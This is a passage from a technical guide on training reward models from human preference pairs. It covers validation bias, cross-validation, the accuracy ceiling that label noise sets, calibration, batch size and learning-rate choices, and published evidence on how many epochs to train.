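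Picking the checkpoint with the best validation score is still sensible, but that score is a biased estimate of the checkpoint's accuracy. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of bias on 2,047 tabular datasets, half of them with fewer than about 1,900 rows, using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of several model configurations inflated AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds by 0.045. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added only 0.008, perhaps because successive stages of one run are similar. The inflation from choosing seeds had disappeared by 5,000 rows. Roth leaves open whether the figures apply to text.

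Comparing checkpoints on the same validation pairs removes much of the noise. Suppose checkpoint A ranks 140 of 200 pairs correctly and checkpoint B ranks 146, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the team had tested them on two separate sets of 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points. On the same set, only the pairs that one checkpoint ranks correctly and the other doesn't affect the difference. If B alone is right on 10 pairs and A alone on 4, the standard error is 1.9 points. The result is still not conclusive, since 14 tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time.

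A smooth validation curve can make results look more precise than they are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve tests every checkpoint on the same questions, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on which questions were chosen. For example, an unusually easy validation set raises the whole curve but leaves it just as smooth.

When comparing two training runs, Wang also averaged the results on each question over five consecutive checkpoints. On 500 coding problems, this increased the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging will probably help less with reward models, because the models in that test sampled their answers randomly, which adds noise that a reward model's scores don't have.

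A mistake in the test can make accuracy appear to peak at one checkpoint when it doesn't. Kirin's first version also reported on a larger evaluator that read both replies together. Its test accuracy was 83.3% after one epoch, 95.2% after two and 62.4% after five, and Kirin attributed the peak to a learning-rate schedule that happened to stop training at the right time. But the test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first position, most strongly at the second epoch. When Kirin averaged over both orders, accuracy rose gradually from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no peak. A reward model that scores each reply separately can't have this bias.

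### Cross-validation when labels are scarce

A team with only 1,000 pairs can use each pair for both training and validation, in different runs. In five-fold cross-validation, the team splits the pairs by prompt into five groups, or folds, of about 200 pairs each. It trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been held out once. This takes five training runs and gives held-out results on all 1,000 pairs.

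The team can choose a stopping point by averaging the five validation curves and finding the epoch with the lowest average loss, then train a final model on all the data for that many epochs. This leaves no labelled pairs for testing the final model.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model being evaluated. Such an estimate is more useful for choosing between training procedures than for judging one finished reward model.

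The usual error bars are also too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the folds' results correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Roth found that 95% intervals calculated from the spread of the fold scores, a common method, contained the true value only 55% of the time. Repeating cross-validation with new random folds doesn't solve this, because it adds no new labels.

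If the team picks the best of several settings by cross-validation, the winner's score is again too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings with a second cross-validation inside each training portion. The outer fold is then not used in the choice. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this method when there are too few data for a separate test set. With four candidate settings and five folds at both levels, nested cross-validation takes 105 training runs instead of 20.

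*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting usually doesn't improve the choice of model enough to justify the extra computation. A team can therefore usually choose its settings without nesting, but it still needs either nesting or an untouched test set if it wants to publish an accuracy.

### The ceiling set by label noise

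Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy, because some of the held-out labels are wrong. The rate at which labellers agree with one another gives an idea of how many. In Dai and colleagues' data it was 69% for helpfulness. Suppose each labeller picks the better response with probability q, which is the same for every pair, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

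q² + (1 − q)² = 0.69, which gives q ≈ 0.81.

A model that always picked the better response would therefore match about 81% of the labels. The same calculation for other published figures gives:

| Labels | Agreement | Ceiling | Reward or cost model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, helpfulness | 69.0% | 81% | 74–78% |
| Dai and colleagues, safety | 66.5% | 79% | 70–76% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | 84% | 72% |
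| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | 66.9% | 79% | 66.5% |

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model nearly matched the agreement between labellers on news summaries. On these assumptions, the model predicts a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would, which is still 12 points short of a perfect model.

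Labelling instructions also affect the ceiling. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead of separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, agreement was only 61.65%, which corresponds to a ceiling of 74%.

The assumption that every pair is equally hard is unrealistic, and dropping it lowers the ceiling. If 38% of pairs have an obvious answer and the other 62% are toss-ups, labellers still agree 69% of the time, but no model can predict more than 69% of the labels. With independent labellers, the ceiling therefore lies between 69% and 81%. Dai and colleagues' best reward model reached 78%, which suggests that their data were closer to the upper end.

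The ceiling also applies only to predicting labels. If most labellers favour long answers, they will agree more often, and a model that has learned the same bias will score higher without judging quality any better.

An estimate of the ceiling helps interpret both training and test results. If only 81% of the labels are correct, a training accuracy of 96% means that the model has memorised many of the wrong ones. On the test set, label noise makes real improvements look smaller. At the same noise level, if the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, each extra point of true accuracy raises measured accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Collecting three labels for each test pair and taking the majority would raise the ceiling from 81% to about 90%, so extra labels can be more useful on the test set than in training.

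### Loss, accuracy and calibration

The invented predictions below, for four validation pairs at two checkpoints, show how loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Each value is the probability the model gives to the judge's choice, so a value below 0.5 means the model misranked the pair.

| Pair | Early probability | Early loss | Late probability | Late loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
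| 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.80 |

Accuracy is 75% at both checkpoints. The later checkpoint is more confident about all four pairs, which reduces the loss slightly on the three it ranks correctly and increases the loss greatly on the one it ranks incorrectly.

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The early checkpoint's average confidence in the response it ranks higher is 75%, the same as its accuracy. The later checkpoint's is 94%, so it is overconfident by 19 points. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to reward models. To calculate it, developers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin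 by its number of predictions.

This measure is unreliable with few labels. If 100 validation pairs fall into five bins of 20, the observed share in a bin will typically be about 8 points off by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model will appear to have a substantial error. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless, for example if it gives every pair a probability of 50%. Calibration and accuracy can improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the most accurate of three models (90.9%) had the lowest calibration error (5.2%), and the least accurate (69.6%) had the highest (26.7%).

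Validation loss is usually the most informative of the three for following a training run, because it reflects changes too small to flip a pair's ranking. But wrong labels affect it strongly. If 19% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible predictions have an average loss of about 0.49.

To check whether loss rises only because the scores are inflated, the team can divide each checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimises its validation loss, then compare the resulting losses. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare reward models similarly in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, first scaling one model's scores so that the average size of its score gaps matches the other's.

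In the example, dividing the later checkpoint's scores by about 2.7 reduces its loss from 0.80 to 0.58, while the best rescaling of the earlier checkpoint's scores gives 0.49. Inflated scores therefore caused most, but not all, of the rise in loss. The misranked pair also went from being the model's least confident prediction to one of its most confident, which rescaling cannot correct.

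## Choosing the batch size and learning rate

A validation set can only help a team pick the best of the checkpoints that a run produces. The batch size and learning rate, which the team has to choose together, largely determine how good those checkpoints are.

### Counting updates

The number of updates in a run is

updates = epochs × training pairs / batch size.

With 500 pairs, a batch size of 64 gives about eight updates per pass. A team that copies a batch size of 512 from a recipe for 500,000 pairs gets only one update per pass, compared with nearly 1,000 in the original run, and has only one checkpoint per pass to choose from.

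The number of updates matters especially with Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less in each update, whatever the size of its gradients. At a learning rate of 0.00001 (1e-5), eight updates can move a parameter by about 0.00008. The 500 updates in the longest runs by Aouad and colleagues could move one by up to 0.005.

Papers report batch sizes in different units. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a reward-modelling paper from NVIDIA, reports a batch size of 128 responses, or 64 preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues counted prompts, each with several pairs. Developers who lack the memory for a large batch often use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. The effective batch size is the total across those small batches, so 16 batches of 4 pairs count as one batch of 64.

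Comparisons between datasets also need similar update counts, since otherwise the model trained on the larger dataset gets more updates as well as more labels. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) trained for two epochs on a dataset of 378,000 pairs to get about as many updates as with a dataset of 700,000.

### Gradient noise

Each pair's gradient reflects both patterns that hold across the dataset and details of that pair, including any labelling mistake. Averaging over the batch keeps the shared part and cancels some of the noise from individual pairs. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

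Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a measure of this in 2018, the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = variance of single-pair gradients, summed over all parameters / squared length of the average gradient.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, explain how it follows from approximating the loss around the current parameters by a bowl. If the bowl has the same curvature h in every direction, one step of plain gradient descent changes the loss on average by

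−ε|G|² + ½ε²h|G|²(1 + N/B),

where ε is the learning rate, |G| the length of the average gradient, N the noise scale and B the batch size. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting and of noise. The best learning rate is (1/h)/(1 + N/B). Twice that rate makes no progress on average, and anything higher raises the loss.

Suppose the noise scale is 64 and the team has 500 pairs. One pass then gives:

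| Batch size | Updates | Best learning rate, as a share of the noise-free best | Progress per update, as a share of a noise-free update | Progress in the whole pass, in noise-free updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63 | 11% | 11% | about 7 |
| 64 | 8 | 50% | 50% | about 4 |
| 512 | 1 | 89% | 89% | about 0.9 |

A large batch makes more progress per update, which suits a company training on billions of words because it can spread the batch over many processors and finish sooner. A team with 500 pairs can easily run 63 updates but is short of labels, so a small batch suits it better because it makes more progress per label.

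Increasing the batch size beyond the critical batch size, which in theory is about equal to the noise scale, only wastes data. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) explains that a less noisy gradient is useful mainly because it permits a higher learning rate, and that the curvature of the loss limits how high that rate can go.

The noise scale also rises during training. In the earlier example, 10% of preference labels are wrong and a general rule gives every pair the same gap d. Correct labels push the gap wider and wrong ones push it back, so the average push is 0.9 − sigmoid(d). This shrinks toward zero as the model fits the data, while the standard deviation of the pushes stays at 0.3.

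| Gap | Average push | Standard deviation | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | about 240 |

At the start, even one pair usually points in the right direction. Once the gap reaches 2, a batch of 64 pairs pushes in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. A real network has many parameters in which pairs can differ, so its noise scale will be larger throughout, but the pattern should be similar. A larger batch or a lower learning rate would reduce the noise late in the run, but by then more training would improve the general rule very little, and the team should consider stopping.

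### Rules for rescaling the learning rate

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, the best learning rate in the formula is almost proportional to the batch size. This gives the linear rule, under which the learning rate doubles when the batch size doubles. The rule applies to plain gradient descent, although *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that a square-root rule was proposed first for that method.

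For Adam, the usual advice is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changes. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is mostly noise when the batch is small. Quadrupling the batch halves the noise, so Adam divides by a number half as large, and the useful part of each step doubles without a change in learning rate. Under the linear rule that part should grow fourfold, so the learning rate only needs to double.

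The two rules differ greatly when the batch size changes by a large factor. If the learning rate is 2e-6 at a batch size of 256, then at a batch size of 16 the square-root rule gives 5e-7 and the linear rule gives 1.25e-7.

Recent work treats the square-root rule as a rough guide. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes it as a local approximation with no universal exponent, because the best rate levels off as the batch approaches the critical size and Adam's running average of squared gradients adjusts slowly when the batch size changes. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) notes that with Adam-style updates the best rate can rise and then fall as batches grow. Its own analysis also finds that the best rule can differ between directions in the same model.

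In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker relationship between batch size and the best learning rate. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and searched for the best Adam settings at each. Between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, the square-root rule calls for a 32-fold increase in the learning rate, but a roughly threefold increase worked better.

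They trace much of small batches' reputation for instability to a different Adam setting, β₂, which controls how quickly Adam forgets old squared gradients. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's contribution halves after about 13.5 updates. That is 865 pairs at a batch size of 64, but only 108 at a batch size of 8, so the estimate becomes much noisier. To keep the memory constant in terms of data, they recommend

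new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size / old batch size).

Reducing the batch size from 64 to 8 changes 0.95 to about 0.994. With this adjustment, Marek and colleagues trained stably at a batch size of 1. Training was also much less sensitive to badly chosen settings when batches were small. At a batch size of 1, the loss stayed close to its best across all the learning rates they tried, while at large batch sizes it rose sharply away from the best setting. This helps teams that can do only a few trial runs. Marek and colleagues also advise against gradient accumulation when training on a single device.

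Most of these experiments trained models to predict ordinary text in a single pass over the data, far from the point where the gradient signal fades. The experiment closest to reward modelling fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for five epochs, and Adam could again use a batch size of 1. But that model learned to write solutions rather than score them, and its training data presumably contained far fewer wrong labels than preference data do.

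Other researchers now rescale several settings together. When the batch size increases by a factor of k, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) multiplies both the learning rate and weight decay by √k and makes the same adjustment to β₂. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each update.

### Measuring the critical batch size

A team can estimate the noise scale from the lengths of gradients at two batch sizes. Suppose the squared length averages 9 in batches of 8 pairs and 2 in batches of 64. The expected squared length is |G|² plus the total variance divided by the batch size, so the variance is (9 − 2)/(1/8 − 1/64) = 64 and |G|² is 1. The noise scale is the ratio of the two, 64. A team that builds its batches by gradient accumulation can compute both lengths during ordinary training.

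The noise-scale estimate may be far from the true critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured that size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using two open language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started several short runs from a saved checkpoint with different batch sizes, rescaled the learning rate by the square-root rule, and trained each run on 2 billion tokens. The critical size was the largest batch whose final loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes. It was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

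Aach and colleagues found smaller discrepancies across more than 400 training runs. The noise scale tended to be too low for models that generate text or images and too high for an image classifier. It also depended on the settings, varying nearly tenfold with the learning rate in one comparison. Studies disagree partly because they define the critical batch size differently. McCandlish's group set it at the point where doubling the batch saves only half as many updates as expected, while later researchers allow only 20% extra work. The method of Merrill and colleagues comes closer to finding the largest batch that does no lasting harm. A reward model is a text model with a classifier's loss, so it isn't clear whether its noise scale would be too low or too high.

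Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to increase the batch size during training. A 1-billion-parameter model whose batch size started at 1,024 documents and doubled twice finished with slightly lower loss than one whose batch size stayed at 1,024 (2.543 compared with 2.549). It also used 43% fewer updates, which saves a company a lot of time. A team with 800 preference pairs has little reason to use this method, because it can train a whole reward model at each candidate batch size, try several learning rates for each, and compare the validation losses.

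### Signs of instability

A learning rate that is too high for the batch size usually causes sudden jumps in the training loss, called loss spikes. In the runs by Aach and colleagues, 12 language models diverged in this way, all at the two highest learning rates. Small batches also cause harmless jumps. In a batch of 8, one mislabelled pair with a gap of −3 adds about 0.38 to the average loss, more than half the loss of an untrained model. If the validation loss doesn't move, the spike probably came from an unlucky batch.

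Scores can also drift up or down together, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when all of them shift equally. The drift doesn't change any ranking in exact arithmetic, but computers often store numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 to save memory. Around 100, neighbouring values in this format are 0.5 apart, so scores of 100.1 and 100.2 would both be stored as 100. A team can detect drift by recording the average and spread of the scores on a fixed set of validation responses at every check.

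Training in bfloat16 can also look stable because the weights aren't changing. Near 0.02, a typical size for a network's weight, bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 1e-5 rounds back to the old value. Aouad and colleagues avoided this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. Marek and colleagues rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

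Large differences between seeds are another warning. A seed determines the starting values of the head and the order of the pairs. Three runs that differ only in their seeds should rank most of the same validation pairs correctly. If they don't, the result depends heavily on chance. Cohere's *Command A* describes averaging the parameters of the best two or three seeds to deal with such variation in a coding model, but doesn't report doing this for reward models.

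Warm-up, gradient clipping and a lower learning rate address different causes of instability.

Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from near zero over the first updates. With Adam, it matters most at the start, when the estimate of each gradient's usual size comes from a single batch. Without warm-up, the first update moves almost every parameter by the full learning rate, as in the three-option example, even where the gradient was pure noise. NVIDIA's reward models in *RLBFF* had 10 warm-up steps in runs of several hundred, while Aouad and colleagues used no warm-up. With 500 pairs and a batch size of 64, 10 steps would take longer than the first pass through the data, so a small team should set the warm-up as a share of the run, such as 5 to 10%.

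Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. It limits the damage from an unusual batch, such as one with several very dissimilar pairs and wrong labels, and keeps that batch from distorting Adam's running averages for many updates. It does little to correct a learning rate that is too high in general, because shortening every gradient by the same factor barely changes Adam's steps. The threshold also has to suit the batch size. With the noise scale of 64 in the example above, gradients have a typical length of about 1.1 at a batch size of 512, 1.4 at 64 and 3 at 8. A threshold of 2 would rarely affect the larger batches but would clip most batches of 8.

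A lower learning rate reduces both overshooting and the effect of noise, and it is the right response when spikes recur or results differ between seeds throughout the run. It also slows learning, and the slowdown can be severe when there are few updates. If the training loss is still close to 0.69 after a full pass, the model has hardly learned anything, and the team should raise the rate or make the batches smaller.

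### Which pairs go into a batch

When several pairs come from the same prompt, how they are grouped into batches can matter as much as the batch size. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled together all the pairs from their labellers' rankings, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so shuffling spread it over up to eight updates, much like training on it for eight epochs.

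They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and divided their combined loss by the number of pairs. Each response now contributed to only one update per pass, and a ranking of nine responses, with 36 pairs, counted no more than a ranking of four, with 6. The overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the model scored each of the nine responses once instead of two responses for each of 36 pairs.

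Related pairs make a batch, like a validation set, less informative than its size suggests. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their gradients, a batch of 64 prompts (384 pairs) is about as noisy as 192 unrelated pairs. A team that groups its pairs by prompt should choose the batch size in prompts. If 500 pairs come from about 83 prompts, a batch of 64 prompts gives one full update per pass and a small remainder, while a batch of 8 prompts gives about ten updates.

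Batches should otherwise be a random mixture of the data. If a team sorts its pairs by source and trains on them in that order, the last source has too much influence on the final model. Some penalties in the loss are also computed from the batch. The sum-to-zero penalty, for example, uses the batch's average score, which is less precise when the batch is small.

### Cohere's two-stage recipe

*Command A* gives one of the more detailed published recipes for a reward model, with very different settings for two kinds of data. The first stage used about 4 million pairs that Cohere classed as lower quality and relabelled with an ensemble of existing reward models. It ran for one epoch at a batch size of 1,024, with a learning rate that peaked at 4e-5 and decayed on a cosine schedule.

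The second stage used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs, a batch size of 16 and a maximum learning rate of 3e-6. Some labels reflected how strongly people preferred one response, and others came from ensembles of models. If an ensemble's label contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. The most trusted pairs and ties had the fixed targets described earlier. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench.

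If the batch sizes count pairs, the first stage made about 3,900 updates, while each pass of the second made about 21,900 with less than a tenth of the data. The second stage's learning rate was 13 times lower, but its ratio of learning rate to batch size was nearly five times higher. Under plain gradient descent, each high-quality pair would therefore have moved the model about five times as far as a lower-quality one.

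The real update counts may be lower because Cohere packed several pairs into each training sample to save computation. If the batch size counts packed samples with four pairs each, for instance, the second stage made about 5,500 updates per pass. Packing can also change how much weight each pair gets. If a developer averages the loss within each sample before averaging over samples, a pair in a sample of two gets four times as much weight as a pair in a sample of eight. Cohere kept the number of pairs per sample as even as possible for this reason.

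If the batch size is 64 times smaller, the learning rate should be 8 times lower under the square-root rule and 64 times lower under the linear rule. Cohere's reduction by a factor of 13 falls between them, but it isn't evidence for either rule, because the second stage also started from a trained reward model and used better labels. Developers commonly lower the rate when continuing from a trained model. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model for answers about images, lowered the learning rate from 1e-5 to 1e-6 in its second stage, which added text-only pairs.

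Cohere used two stages because its developers saw the collapse on a second pass over the same data. They don't report comparing other batch sizes or learning rates, so although the recipe worked for one company with millions of labels, its settings may not all be necessary.

### Settings that developers report

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, and *OR Else* (2026) trained its reward model on 8,000. The table lists both models with the recipes above, along with the number of updates calculated for one pass through the data.

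| Source | Pairs | Model size | Batch size | Peak learning rate | Updates per pass | What the developers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OR Else* | 8,000 | 1B frozen, head of 1 million parameters trained | 8 | 2e-4 | 1,000 | Neither setting |
| *RLBFF*, Bradley–Terry model | about 40,000 | 70B | 64 (128 responses) | 1e-6 | about 600 | Rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 3e-6 |
| *Skywork-Reward* | 80,000 | 8B and 27B | 128 | 2e-6 (8B), 1e-6 (27B) | 625 | Neither setting |
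| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 | 72B | 256 | 2e-6 | 320 | Model size and epochs, neither setting |
| Aouad and colleagues | up to 300,000 | 0.6B to 4B | 600 | 1e-5 | 500 | Rates of 2e-6 and 1e-5 |
| *Command A*, stage 1 | about 4 million | – | 1,024 | 4e-5 | about 3,900 | Neither setting |
| *Command A*, stage 2 | about 350,000 | – | 16 | 3e-6 | about 21,900 | Neither setting |

Most of these numbers are therefore settings that developers reported using. The evidence on learning rates is a little better than on batch sizes. Aouad and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training worked anywhere from 2e-6 to 4e-5. They then tried 2e-6 and 1e-5 on 75,000 comparisons and each time chose the higher rate, based on its loss on 512 validation comparisons from 64 prompts. Those pilot runs had only 125 updates, which may have favoured the higher rate. In the *RLBFF* search, by contrast, the best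 Bradley–Terry model used the lowest of the three rates, and a differently trained reward model did best at 2e-6. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also includes a learning-rate sweep, from 1e-6 to 2e-5.

The high rates in the table mostly belong to small models, and *Skywork-Reward* used half the rate for its larger model. Model size is therefore a sensible guide to where to start searching, although data and batch size vary along with it. Training only a head needs much higher rates, since the rest of the network stays fixed. Even then, many updates at a high rate don't guarantee a good fit, because so little of the model can change. The *OR Else* head had 3,000 updates over three epochs at 2e-4 and ranked only 60 to 61% of its own training pairs correctly.

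Reward models can evidently work with very different combinations of batch size and learning rate. The small language model project *SmolTulu* (2024) trained one reward model with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 4e-5, and another with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 7.5e-7. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 100 times higher for the first model.

Direct comparisons of batch sizes come from much larger datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained its final models on 26 million pairs, increased the batch size from 256 to 10,240 with no change in final performance and about 35% less computation. It also switched from a decaying learning rate to a constant one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the batch size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) searched batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 for a preliminary stage of reward-model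 training and fitted a formula to the results. For the full run, the formula gave a batch size of 4,343, about four times the largest tested.

None of these comparisons covers a dataset with hundreds of pairs, where 256 is already a large batch. For the team with 800 training pairs, a batch size between 8 and 32 looks more suitable because it gives 25 to 100 updates per pass. If its model has about a billion parameters and it trains all of them, 3e-6, 1e-5 and 3e-5 would be reasonable learning rates to try first. If the lowest or highest rate works best, the team should extend the range in that direction. If it later changes the batch size, it should search for the learning rate again instead of relying on a scaling rule.

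## How many passes over the data the evidence supports

Another pass over the training pairs updates the model further without requiring new labels. These updates can strengthen general rules that the model has only partly learned, but they can also lead it to memorise individual pairs. Most developers have trained reward models for a single epoch. The evidence for that choice is weaker than its popularity suggests, and the best number of epochs depends heavily on the learning rate.

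### Origins of the one-epoch convention

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes several failed attempts to train a single network as both policy and reward model, in the hope that each task would help with the other. The policy had 2 million episodes, but the reward model had at most 60,000 labelled samples, so training both at the same pace would have meant about 33 passes over the labelled samples. The researchers couldn't keep up performance on both tasks without many reward epochs, which led to overfitting, so they kept the networks separate. This is a good reason to avoid dozens of passes, but it isn't much evidence for or against a second one.

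InstructGPT provides more direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch, with a learning rate that started at 9e-6 and fell to a tenth of that. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one epoch quickly made the validation loss worse. They don't report the loss after each epoch or whether accuracy also fell. It may not have, because loss can rise sharply while the rankings stay the same, as in the earlier examples of inflated scores.

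Later developers often relied on this experience instead of repeating the comparison. *RewardBench 2* lists six projects from 2022 to 2024 that trained for one epoch, including InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2, and four from 2024 that trained for two or more. HelpSteer2 appears on both lists. The paper also notes that developers who released models trained for more than one epoch hadn't explained the choice with experiments.

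*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work for the claim that training for one epoch is the best way to avoid overfitting. *D2PO* (2024), by several of the same researchers, repeats the claim in almost the same words. In practice, both projects used held-out results to decide when to stop, usually after one or two epochs in *A Long Way to Go* and one to three in *D2PO*, which started its reward models on only 1,600 examples.

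One pass is still common in new work. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues trained for one epoch on every dataset, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The smallest run made one update and the largest made 500, so some of the improvement they attribute to more data may come from more updates.

### The RewardBench 2 sweep

*RewardBench 2* contains a much more detailed comparison. The Allen Institute for AI developed this benchmark and also trained 120 reward models to study what affects the scores. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on these. The overall score is the average across six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally correct.

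In the main sweep, the developers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, on 270,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o. They tried one, two and three epochs at three learning rates. They then repeated the comparison at one learning rate with 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, and with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the starting model.

| Starting model | Pairs | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
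|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 270,000 | 1e-6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | 270,000 | 3e-6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | 270,000 | 2e-5 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | 80,000 (Skywork) | 3e-6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | 270,000 | 3e-6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower rates, while at the highest rate every additional epoch made the model worse. Since the learning rate limits the size of each Adam step, three epochs at 1e-6 allow about as much movement as one epoch at 3e-6, and both runs scored 60.0. Sorting all nine runs in the main sweep by learning rate times epochs gives a single curve that rises and then falls:

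| Learning rate × epochs (millionths) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 (both runs) | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

In this sweep, how far the weights move in total predicts the score well, whether the movement comes from larger steps or more passes. One epoch at a learning rate of 2e-5 scored lower than one epoch at 1e-6, and repetition can't be the reason because both runs used the data only once. If the pattern is general, one epoch at 6e-6 should do about as well as two at 3e-6, but the sweep doesn't include that comparison.

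Total movement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Verhoeven and colleagues saw signs of memorisation at the start of each new epoch. A high learning rate can also do damage unrelated to memorisation, such as overwriting useful knowledge from the network's earlier training.

### How far the sweep can be trusted

The sweep reports one score per setting, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds. Two pairs of models elsewhere in the benchmark allow a rough estimate. The models in each pair had the same starting point, data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9, which suggests that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Two pairs are a very small sample, but by this measure the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points from a second epoch in the main sweep look real, as does the fall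 of 5.8 points at 2e-5. The gains of 1.1 points on the Skywork data and 0.3 with Qwen could easily be chance.

The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. With Qwen, the second epoch raised the score on ties from 47.5 to 62.4, while the average of the other five domains fell from 66.6 to 64.0. A developer who doesn't care about ties would have preferred the one-epoch model. With Tulu at 3e-6, the average of the other five domains rose too, from 61.7 to 64.9.

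After the sweep, the developers dropped three epochs and tried one and two in the rest of their experiments. Of the 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and data, eight were trained for two epochs. This supports trying both, but not preferring two. Each of the 18 models was the best of several runs, so chance probably decided some of the close cases.

The results provide little evidence about small datasets, since even the Skywork set is 100 times as large as the example team's 800 training pairs. A team with so little data may need several passes to update the model enough times, but each pass also trains it on the same few labelling mistakes again.

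### Other comparisons

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues also tried training their 72-billion-parameter reward model for more than one epoch, but one epoch gave the best results. They don't report scores for the longer runs or say how many epochs those had. The difference may have been small, since the chosen model's score of 95.2% on the original RewardBench, their main test for selecting reward models, left little room for improvement.

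Singhal and colleagues trained their reward models for five epochs to study how the score gaps developed. They used a learning rate of 1e-5 and three datasets, with 18,000, 40,000 and 100,000 training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs had not fallen significantly by the end. However, the test set for the smallest dataset had only 1,600 pairs and accuracy was about 62%, which gives a 95% interval of ±2.4 points. A fall of 2 to 3 points, which Verhoeven and colleagues saw over three epochs, could have gone unnoticed there.

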